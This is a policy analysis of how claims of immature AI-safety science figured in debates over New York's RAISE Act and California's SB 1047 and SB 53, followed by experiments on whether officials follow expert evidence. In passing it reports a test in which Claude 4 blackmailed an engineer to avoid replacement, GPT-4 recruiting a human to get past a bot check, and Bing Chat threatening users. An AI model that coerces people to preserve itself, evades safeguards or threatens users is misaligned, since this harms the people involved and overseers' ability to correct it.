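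The AI Alliance, which represents open-source developers, argued in its *Statement in Opposition to NY RAISE Act* (2025) that the amount of computing used in training is "a bad proxy for actual risk", because small, efficient models already compete with the largest ones. If so, the bill would miss some dangerous models. That is a reason to change the criterion for coverage, possibly to a broader one, but it gives little support to the Alliance's conclusion that the bill should not move forward.

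### Experts are divided

The argument most relevant to the claim that disagreement delays policy, that researchers disagree about catastrophic risk, is the hardest to find in the New York letters. The coalition, the investors, the Consumer Technology Association and the AI Alliance never mention such a dispute. Neither does *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (Hedger, 2025), which Hedger sent to Hochul on June 17 for the trade association NetChoice. The AI Alliance even appeals to agreement, introducing its point about efficiency with "As most experts know".

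The policy analyst Will Rinehart gives a closer example in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (2024). After about a dozen meetings with people worried about existential risk, he endorsed the economist Tyler Cowen's "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario for the future is unlikely. Yet he wanted society to be "pressing the pedal on progress", and to accept even large existential risks if advanced AI reduced mortality. He did not conclude from his agnosticism that government should stay neutral.

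Anyone who argues that government shouldn't take a side in the dispute has to show that doing nothing is neutral. Rinehart cites 1994 work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck to argue that a society that holds back a technology as a precaution loses the technology's benefits in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to a legislature that holds back a rule. For the argument to hold, the dispute must also be relevant to the rule in question, and it may not be if the rule is inexpensive.

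Lobbyists may avoid this argument because saying that experts are divided means admitting that some of them think the danger is real. Lobbyists can call the danger "speculative" without admitting this. The disagreement could still help them even if they never mention it, since a legislator who knew that researchers agreed the danger was real would find it harder to believe that it was speculative.

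### Study first, legislate later

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". He meant the risks that AI adds to those of existing computer systems. The web version of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes him alongside *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 coauthors ask for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy.

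Casado would postpone any departure from existing law. Bommasani and his coauthors, by contrast, leave room for measures that commit governments to less, and they call for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though they don't say what role regulators should play.

Waiting for research makes sense only if someone will do the research, it can answer the question, and some result would end the wait. Casper and colleagues put the most emphasis on the last condition. Bommasani's group proposes four milestones, beginning with a taxonomy of risks, but a detailed public database of AI risks already existed when they wrote. Casper and colleagues ask what would meet that milestone if the database doesn't. Unless people who ask for more study say what result would be enough, they can repeat the request after each new study.

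### The campaign to preempt state laws

In the largest attempt to defer AI regulation in the United States in 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws. A Senate committee replaced it with a requirement that jurisdictions pause AI regulation to receive part of a $500 million infrastructure fund, Roll Call reported. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* cites a Financial Times report that lobbyists for Meta, Google and Microsoft supported the moratorium. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

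*AI Audits* reports that supporters of the moratorium argued mainly that companies would face a patchwork of inconsistent state laws. Someone can believe that and still consider the evidence of danger overwhelming. The patchwork argument applies to every state rule but to no federal rule, so it supports delay only until Congress acts. Hedger listed it first among his five objections to the RAISE Act. The other four were misplaced liability, vague standards, lost innovation and compelled speech, and none of them depended on missing evidence.

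### Why the available evidence may mislead

Casper and colleagues, writing in February 2025, accept that policy needs evidence. They argue that the AI field produces a skewed supply of it, so a government that acts only on existing findings will neglect some risks. They describe six sources of bias:

- **Selective disclosure.** After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.
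- **Ease of measurement.** Researchers can readily detect openly hostile statements about a group, while subtler associations survive training. Many tests of harmlessness turned out to track a model's general ability.
- **Lack of precedent.** The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and that record led engineers to neglect warnings.
- **Who does the research.** White and Asian English-speaking men dominate the field, and its culture is fairly uniform, which may lead it to overlook problems such as caste discrimination in India.
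- **Research values.** In 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, values related to performance far outnumbered user rights and ethical principles.
- **Industry ties.** A large majority of the computer science faculty in one study had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

These biases make the failure to find a danger weaker evidence that none exists, but they don't show that a catastrophe is likely. Some researchers and advocacy groups have built careers and funding on catastrophic risk, so not all biases in the field favor complacency. The evidence about values is also indirect, because a paper that presents a faster algorithm as an achievement may contain no evidence about danger either way.

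Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing information. They propose 15 goals for process rules and check seven jurisdictions against them.

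| Goal | Fully in place, February 2025 | Partly in place or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | Brazil, China |
| Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea | US |
| Basic information and intended uses | EU | Brazil, Canada, China, South Korea |
| Internal risk assessments | Brazil, EU, South Korea | Canada, China |
| Independent risk assessments | None | China, EU, South Korea |
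| Plans to reduce risks to society | EU | Brazil, China, South Korea |
| Monitoring reports after release | EU | None |
| Documented security measures | EU | China |
| Documented computing use | None | EU, US |
| Documented shutdown procedures | Brazil | Canada, EU |
| Access to these documents for regulators and, with redactions, the public | None | Canada, China, EU, South Korea |
| Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its peers' | None | None |
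| Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea |
| Whistleblower protection | China, EU | None |
| Incident reporting | Brazil, EU | None |

The comparison predates the state laws that California and New York passed later in 2025, and it lists Brazil's bill as enacted although only the Senate had approved it. Britain had only one item on the list, an institute.

Most of the goals concern documents because lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, since an opposing lawyer may later show those notes to a jury. A duty to record risks would stop companies from following that advice. Once regulators and courts can read the records, a company has a reason to act on the dangers it identifies, because ignoring them leaves it legally exposed.

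In the earlier worked example's terms, a process rule costs little and raises the chance that waiting will reveal who is right. Casper and colleagues add that the main developers have already promised to take some of the most burdensome steps on the list, such as risk assessments. They also address the fear that documentation will lead to stricter rules, arguing that if it does, it will be because legislators found the information persuasive.

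The distinction is harder to apply than they suggest. A duty to describe protections becomes substantive once someone has to judge whether the protections are adequate, as the RAISE Act's wording required. Even rules that cost little to comply with face objections that better evidence wouldn't remove. For example, Hedger cites a 2024 appeals court decision to argue that making companies describe potential harms compels speech.

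Still, the New York letters are a good example of what they complained about. The RAISE Act consisted mostly of procedural rules, and its opponents called for stronger evidence of danger while opposing requirements that would have helped produce it.

### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Drawing on *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, Casper and colleagues link these demands for evidence to a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased science and told the press that there wasn't enough evidence to act. S. J. Green, who had helped to run such a campaign as head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

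To show how similar the arguments are, the paper prints three quotations with their subjects removed and asks readers to guess which is about AI. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time" and mentioned "major disagreement". The third quotation comes from a 2024 letter by Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues about a California AI bill.

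The exercise is effective, but similar wording doesn't show that the speakers are similarly wrong. A person who correctly doubted a false alarm would use the same sentences. The tobacco and oil campaigns were dishonest because companies publicly questioned harms that their own scientists had found.

The parallel with AI is weak on that point. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton skeptics, are academics who publish their reasoning, and several frontier companies publicly affirm the danger. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an op-ed for Transformer, the bill's sponsor Alex Bores could cite the companies' acknowledgment that their models might enable catastrophic harm. Researchers also can't count deaths from an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened, the way they could count deaths from smoking by 1965.

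The parallel is closer when it comes to money and private information. Five of the 17 people who signed *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had company ties that the article did not disclose, including a Meta vice president and founders of AI businesses. Casper and colleagues are right to object, but these ties don't determine whether the argument is sound, and the other twelve signed it too. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems, as the Bing Chat case illustrates, so outsiders can't rule out that a company has found something alarming and kept it quiet.

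A company can also acknowledge a risk and still oppose a rule. Transformer reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic, which regularly warns of catastrophe, thought the RAISE Act was too broad and a danger to smaller firms. Bores compared some opponents with tobacco and oil companies, but he was complaining about their spending. The American Innovators Network, a coalition that includes Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth over $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising, by Transformer's count. It used the advertisements to warn about lost jobs and harm to startups.

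### When supporters overstate agreement

Advocates of rules can distort expert opinion in the other direction. For example, the 2023 survey only partly supports Tokson's claim about how much risk most AI experts see. He made that claim in a legal article, though, and the sponsors of the RAISE Act, Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, were more careful. In *Trump's Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway*, a statement against federal preemption, they quoted a list of harms that future systems "may" cause, without claiming a consensus about them.

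Advocates can also exaggerate more subtly, without saying anything false. Supporters of the bill could point to endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and other prominent researchers. A legislator who hears only from these researchers may assume that the field agrees. Similarly, when a company admits that its models could enable an engineered pandemic, officials have evidence that the danger is possible but learn little about how probable it is.

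### Whether the argument changed anything

The removal of the audit requirement from the RAISE Act is the best candidate for an effect of this argument. The requirement was in the version that the Consumer Technology Association attacked on June 9, but not in the version that NetChoice asked Hochul to veto eight days later. Opponents had made their most specific argument about immature testing against this provision. But MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that the audits had also raised concerns about cost, and that the same amendments removed protection for employees who flag risks. None of the letters had objected to that protection, so legislators were evidently trimming the bill for other reasons as well.

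They may have deferred audits without rejecting them. A later bill in the New York State Senate would make large developers hire an outside verifier every year.

The bill passed the legislature in June despite this argument. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that industry groups had "lobbied unsuccessfully" before the vote. Hochul's rewrite in December removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her changes brought the law close to California's, which fits the argument against a patchwork of state laws better than any argument about evidence. Tech:NYC, a trade group, praised that alignment in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025).

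In New York, lobbyists used the argument and one matching provision was removed, but no legislator or governor is on record saying that weak evidence changed their mind. The clearest official use of the argument came from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom cited the need for "empirical evidence and science" as a reason for his 2024 veto.

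## California from the 2024 veto to the 2025 law

In September 2024, Newsom vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill (SB) 1047. Exactly a year later, he signed another of Wiener's bills on frontier AI, SB 53. In between, he had a group of experts study the issue and write a report. Because the governor and the bills' author were the same both times, it is easier to examine whether unsettled science delayed the law and whether the report ended the delay.

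### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed a draft in June, nobody knew of a model that large.

Before training such a model, the bill would have required developers to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety protocol that specified the tests they would run. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and add reasonable safeguards. They could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill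 would also have required developers to hire outside auditors, and operators of large computing clusters to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

According to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

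Wiener softened the bill as it moved through the legislature. *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, an August 2024 San Francisco Chronicle story carried by Government Technology, describes amendments that Anthropic had suggested. They allowed the attorney general to sue only after harm had occurred or when a threat to public safety was imminent. Wiener also dropped the threat of perjury charges against developers who certified a model as reasonably safe and turned out to be wrong.

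### The appeal to unsettled science

On August 7, 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, urged Wiener's colleagues to put the bill aside for further study. In her letter, she called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

Her most specific complaint was that the bill based liability on testing guidance that nobody had finished writing. Without standardized evaluations, a developer could not confirm whether its model might cause a critical harm, so it could not be sure it was obeying the law. She also saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and cited a paper that Sayash Kapoor, one of the two Princeton skeptics, wrote with others. She wrote that the bill largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and other harms that were already happening.

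The complaint about testing is a reasonable objection to a ban on releasing risky models. It doesn't apply to the provisions for protecting whistleblowers and building a public computing cluster for researchers, both of which Lofgren supported.

On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill, which the legislature had not yet passed. They too called the methods for understanding and regulating AI immature, Government Technology reports, and they expected "very little public safety benefit". Four days later, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly, citing "significant disagreement within the AI safety field" and concluding that there was no evidentiary basis for so restrictive a law (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). This argument from disagreement is very hard to find in the New York letters.

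They cited disagreement over scope, taxonomies and definitions, and didn't mention the probability of catastrophe. Researchers who classify AI risks differently can still agree that a model is dangerous if it helps someone build a biological weapon, and SB 1047 itself defined which harms it covered. The dispute they cited therefore gave legislators little reason to wait. Much of their case also had nothing to do with evidence. They feared for open-source development and the American lead over China, and they wanted the state to defer to Congress.

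Industry groups were blunter. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. In Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, one of the group's directors accused legislators of passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies".

Wiener replied to Lofgren on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified weapons capabilities as a potential threat from their models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had just published detailed draft guidance on testing, and the largest developers had already promised similar safety measures to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. Wiener wrote that if legislators insisted on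 waiting until standards were completely clear, they would never legislate.

That last point exaggerates Lofgren's position, since she had not asked for complete clarity, but she also had not said what result of further study would satisfy her. Gandhi disputed her reading of the bill in *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter for its co-sponsor Encode Justice. He wrote that the bill required developers only to take "reasonable care", not to follow NIST's guidance. A court applying that standard would ask what a careful developer could have done with the methods available, so immature tests would not have made the duty impossible to meet. Developers would have had to guess what a court might expect, which is a smaller problem than the one Lofgren described.

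Four professors wrote to California's leaders on the same day as Lofgren. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) conceded that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but considered them "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing and basic precautions. They described the bill as light-touch because it involved no licensing and relied on companies to assess their own models. If it was as light-touch as they said, legislators could have backed it without first deciding which experts were right about catastrophe. The professors also predicted that striking out the bill's basic measures would look like an even clearer mistake within a year, once developers had released the next generation of models.

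The legislature passed the bill despite arguments that the science was immature. The Senate had approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly approved the bill in late August, after all three congressional letters. If the argument delayed a law, it did so by influencing the governor.

### What the veto message asked for

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for his veto. One concerned missing evidence, and the other was that the bill regulated models by size. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so a law that covered only the most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system and did not consider whether a system worked with sensitive data or in high-risk settings.

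The objection about small models concerns the bill's design. Research might show how dangerous those models are, but legislators could have changed which models the bill covered without waiting for that research. If taken seriously, the objection is also a reason to pass a broader law.

Newsom's position on evidence was far from Lofgren's. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences, but he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

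Newsom never defined that phrase. A trajectory is a path over time, so he seems to have wanted evidence of where capabilities were heading, which researchers can collect before anyone is hurt. A trend in test results would not fully answer Lofgren's complaint that mass-casualty harm was hypothetical. Newsom also never mentioned disagreement among experts. He wrote as though the necessary analysis was missing, rather than as though experts had done it and reached conflicting results.

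Newsom's veto was a deferral, since he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. Lofgren had asked for more study without saying who should do it, and Newsom commissioned the study himself. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024), she praised the veto and repeated that any framework should rest on empirical data. She also said that the federal government should handle the matter, a condition that no California study could have met.

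### The expert report

Newsom chose three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino "Tino" Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, calling it "overly and arbitrarily restrictive" (quoted in CalChamber, 2024). *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) describes the group's task as helping California develop workable guardrails, with a focus on the "trajectory analysis" that the veto had called for.

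The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released the final version on June 17. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had asked in 2024 for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. The reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, Kapoor's fellow skeptic. Inioluwa Deborah Raji helped write the report. Lofgren and Eshoo had cited one of her papers as evidence that the field was divided.

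*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) said that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm. It noted that experts disagree about how likely this is, and did not try to settle the question. It said California would "nonetheless" have to develop ways of governing powerful AI, because early choices are hard to undo.

The experts also agreed with Lofgren that the science was immature, noting that nobody had a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Lofgren had concluded that legislators should put the bill aside, but the experts argued that policymakers should accept more kinds of evidence, including simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, and should adopt rules that produce better evidence. They took no position on any particular bill, but their reasoning removed the main scientific argument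 against legislating.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach. They wanted developers to publish information about their safety practices and testing, and governments to protect whistleblowers, give outside evaluators legal protection, and collect reports of harm after a model's release. If a law needed a cutoff for coverage, they wanted regulators to be able to update the number or replace the measure. They thought that computing power, if a law used it at all, might work best as an easy first filter for deciding which developers deserve closer scrutiny.

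The report also described what had changed since the veto, citing statements from developers. Google had announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that a version due within months might make major attacks ten times cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Outsiders could not easily check these claims about future models, but the forecasts were evidence about a trajectory, which Newsom had asked for. They also gave some support to the prediction the four professors had made eight months before OpenAI's statement, although no catastrophe had occurred.

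### From the report to SB 53

In July 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations. They quoted its report on nearly every major part of the bill, from the definition of catastrophic risk to whistleblower protection. They twice quoted the 2025 International AI Safety Report on the evidence dilemma, first to answer critics who thought the evidence was too limited to justify regulation. They also credited Newsom with stressing "the evidence dilemma" in his veto, although he hadn't used the term and the international report came out four months after the veto.

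Committee staff acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about the danger from rogue or deceptive AI, partly because there was little evidence, though the amount was growing. They treated this disagreement as a reason for a law that makes companies disclose what they know, whereas Lofgren and Eshoo had presented it as an obstacle to legislating.

SB 53 demanded much less of developers than SB 1047 had.

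| | SB 1047 | SB 53, as the committee amended it in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train; operators of large computing clusters | Developers that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $100 million |
| Harms in question | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
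| Safety protocol | Must give assurance against unreasonable risk | Must explain how, if at all, the developer handles catastrophic risk |
| Release of a risky model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must publish its test results and reasoning |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | Developer must disclose whether it can |
| Outside audits | Required | Required from 2030 |
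| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Three tiers, highest for knowing violations that create a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe; 30 days to fix the least serious violations before any penalty |

Legislators weakened the bill again before Newsom signed it. They removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and capped penalties at $1 million per violation, a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first offense with a $100 million model.

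SB 1047 and SB 53 differ mainly on liability. Under SB 1047, a developer could have broken the law by releasing a model that was too dangerous. Under SB 53, a developer that releases the same model complies if it publishes its protocol, follows it, reports incidents and tells the truth about the risk. Unlike SB 1047, which was largely substantive, SB 53 is therefore mostly a process rule, the kind that Casper and colleagues defend as a response to weak evidence.

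Newsom's objection to regulating models by size seems to have mattered less than his veto message suggests. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, still left out small specialized models, and added a revenue test that narrowed coverage further. Giving regulators the power to update the threshold was not new, since the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 had done the same. Newsom may have been willing to accept a crude cutoff once developers who crossed it faced only paperwork.

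### What moved California

The report clearly influenced the contents of SB 53. Committee staff used it to justify specific amendments, including the disclosure of capability thresholds and a yearly public summary of incidents. Whether it influenced California's decision to pass a law is much harder to establish, because most of the bill had a precedent in SB 1047. In August 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo had already endorsed that bill's whistleblower protections and public computing cluster, and had called new public reporting requirements a positive change. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked members of California's congressional delegation to enact the provisions they had supported, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. A disclosure law might have won over some of SB 1047's critics a year earlier,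 even without the report.

Bommasani and colleagues called outside assessment "essential", and committee staff defended it at length, even though commenters on the draft report had warned that few qualified evaluators existed. The audit provision still didn't become law, so the experts' backing was evidently not enough to overcome strong objections.

New evidence probably contributed, but the committee's list of dangers includes both old and new findings. Staff cited a test, conducted after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid replacement. They also cited two findings that were public before the veto: a 2022 experiment in which a modified drug-design system generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons within six hours, and GPT-4's attempt to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to block bots.

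Industry opposition partly softened. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed SB 1047 outright, but by July 2025 it and several trade groups opposed SB 53 "unless amended". Anthropic had by then published its own transparency proposal, and the committee took the $100 million revenue threshold from it. SB 53 was weaker and gave companies less to fear, so these shifts may have been more a result of the bill's content than an independent cause of its passage.

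Federal politics had also changed. Newsom's office released the report while Congress was considering the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and in his announcement he attacked President Trump before describing the findings. Newsom had already written that state action might be warranted without action by Congress. He now had a stronger reason to act and stood to benefit politically from doing so.

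Nobody can separate these causes by looking at one state and one governor. New York is a partial comparison. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act before California's final report came out, so legislators there did not need a commissioned study to act. However, Governor Hochul later brought the law close to California's.

Opponents also showed little sign of seeing the risk differently. According to CalChamber, Li criticized SB 1047 for its restrictiveness and its effect on open-source development, so she could lead a report that warned of irreversible harm without reversing herself. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a coalition argued that the bill's fundamental problem was its regulation of model development, which SB 53 also regulates. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed SB 53 in July 2025,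 after the expert report. Newsom did change his decision, but he had already accepted in 2024 that the danger was real.

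## Whether expert agreement moves legislators

California's experience can't show what scientific advice achieves by itself, because too much else changed at the same time. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by giving expert findings to randomly chosen officials and comparing their answers or actions with those of officials who received nothing. The main experiments deal with housing, drugs, taxes and veterans' benefits rather than AI. But the claim that disagreement delays policy assumes that officials care what experts think, and these experiments can test that assumption.

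### How officials respond to one sentence about experts

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021), published in the American Political Science Review, is the most direct test. Lee surveyed 690 American officials, including state legislators, their staff, and county, city and town officials, with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. They read a brief description of a policy and of the main doubt about it. For each policy, about half of them, chosen at random, also read one sentence about what researchers at several universities had concluded. Everyone then estimated what share of the relevant experts held that view and rated their own support for the policy on a seven-point scale.

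Lee reports the effects as fractions of each scale. In more familiar units, they were roughly as follows.

| Issue | Conclusion that officials read | Rise in estimated share of experts who agree | Shift toward the experts, all officials | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | They do not increase drug use | 8 percentage points | 0.2 points out of 7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
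| Ban on genetically modified crops | The foods are safe to eat | 6 percentage points | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rent control | It does not increase the overall availability of affordable housing | 11 percentage points | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Officials raised their estimates of expert agreement on all three issues. Their positions changed by a statistically significant amount on two of them, but the change on needle exchanges was small and not significant. An official can therefore accept that experts agree and still not follow them.

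Lee concludes that officials moved toward the evidence regardless of which party it suited. The finding on needle exchanges is awkward for Republicans, and the other two are awkward for Democrats. Democrats moved on genetically modified food, and the two parties' shifts did not differ significantly on any issue. The evidence that Republicans moved toward an awkward finding is weaker, because they shifted by only about a tenth of a point on needle exchanges.

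The result also depends on how Lee codes the answers. When he counted only whether officials sided with the experts, the sentence about rent control raised the share who did by 21 percentage points among Republicans and 5 among Democrats, a significant difference. Lee acknowledges that this version gives stronger evidence that both party loyalty and a wish to be accurate influence officials. He adds that some officials already held the available position closest to the experts' view and so could not move further toward it, which could hide further differences between the parties.

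Lee then showed the same sentence to the officials who hadn't seen it and asked them again. On average they moved 0.2 to 0.4 points. Those who had opposed the experts' position moved about as far as undecided officials, or farther. Gaines emphasizes this result in *Does expert opinion matter to politicians?*, a summary for the American Political Science Association. This part of the study is less convincing than the first because it had no comparison group and the repeated questions began "In light of this information", which encourages people to change their answers. People who give an extreme answer also tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever they have read in between.

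In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran Lee's published code for the Institute for Replication. They reproduced the study almost perfectly and found only minor inconsistencies between the code and the article. This is good evidence that Lee calculated his results correctly, but it doesn't show that a new sample of officials would respond the same way.

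### Whether officials care how good the evidence is

If expert disagreement makes officials demand more proof, they should respond more to strong evidence than to weak evidence. *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, a 2025 Good Authority article, describes an experiment that found this pattern. Daniel Bergan and three colleagues surveyed 232 elected local officials, including mayors, city council members and school board members. The survey covered two policies that conservatives favor, stand-your-ground laws and a crime-reduction strategy called focused deterrence, and two that liberals favor, cash assistance and rent control. Each official saw either strong evidence (several studies with large samples) or weak evidence (one small study or an anecdote) on two of the four policies. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence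 barely changed it.

In Bergan's experiment, strong research raised officials' support for rent control by over a point. In Lee's, a sentence about economists' conclusions lowered support by half a point. Both messages could be accurate, because rent control can have several effects. But an official's position evidently depends partly on which research someone shows them, and lobbyists on both sides of an AI bill can also choose which research to show legislators.

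Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) found in *What policymakers want* that officials paid much less attention to quality. In November 2025 they showed 1,713 local government employees pairs of invented programs for reducing evictions, youth crime or staff burnout, and asked which program, if any, they would recommend. They randomly varied 15 details of each program, including how researchers had evaluated it, what it cost and whether the city council liked it.

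Participants were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a program when the study reported a large effect than when it reported none. Using a randomized experiment instead of a focus group added only 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Increasing the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2 points, and a favorable rather than unfavorable political context added 8.9. Participants also rated the same kind of study as more trustworthy when it reported a large effect.

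The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Spohn and colleagues varied the quality of the evidence separately from the size of the effect, while Bergan's strong messages may also have described more impressive results. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational research.

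Spohn and colleagues also asked some participants which program they would implement and others which they would test in a pilot. The two groups' results did not differ. If officials wanted more proof before making a bigger commitment, rigor should have mattered more to the group choosing a program to implement. This is evidence against the idea that doubt leads officials to ask for further study, but the sample is weak for this purpose. Only 2.5% of the participants held elected office, only 0.7% of the people invited took part, and the participants' choices had no real consequences.

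### From stated opinions to decisions

Officials risk nothing by changing an answer in a confidential survey, so the political scientist Adam Zelizer tested whether information would lead legislators to back a bill publicly. As he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he worked as an unpaid intern for a bipartisan veterans' caucus in a Southern state legislature. About 75 of the roughly 100 members of the lower house agreed to meet him. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four at random, with a one-page report and about 15 minutes of discussion. For every 20 legislators he briefed on a bill, about one more became a cosponsor.

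Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 with legislators who shared offices. When he briefed one legislator, the effect on the office mate was about 60% as large. Briefings given by an advocate for veterans had no detectable effect. Zelizer suggests that legislators may discount someone who plainly wants the bill to pass, but he is cautious about this result because he did not observe those meetings. If legislators do discount advocates, that matters for AI bills, because the letters that legislators in New York and California received came largely from people who had already taken a side.

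These briefings explained what a bill would do and did not report a scientific consensus. Cosponsorship also does not mean that a bill will become law. One of the bills would have stopped students in military training from exhausting a state scholarship before they graduated. Few politicians would attack such a proposal, but it failed because it cost money. Zelizer cites earlier experiments in which Bergan arranged for voters to contact their legislators. This made the legislators 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill, about three times the effect of a briefing, although the bills and outcomes were different.

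In the same Niskanen Center interview, Christian Fong describes how expertise spreads in Congress. He looked at members who joined a committee mid-session, when little else was changing. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session. They already voted together 73% of the time, so this removed a substantial part of their remaining disagreement. Adding up such effects across all committees, Fong estimates that members decide between 5% and 30% of roll-call votes by following better-informed colleagues. The effect was stronger across party lines, partly because members of the same party already disagree less.

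Fong infers expertise from committee service and did not observe the conversations. A committee seat may also bring bargaining power, so some of the extra votes could be favors. If members do defer to specialists this often, a few trusted colleagues can determine what a whole chamber believes about a scientific dispute. Zoe Lofgren's seat on the House science committee put her in a good position to shape her colleagues' views on SB 1047, though nobody knows whether those who joined her veto request relied on her judgment of the science.

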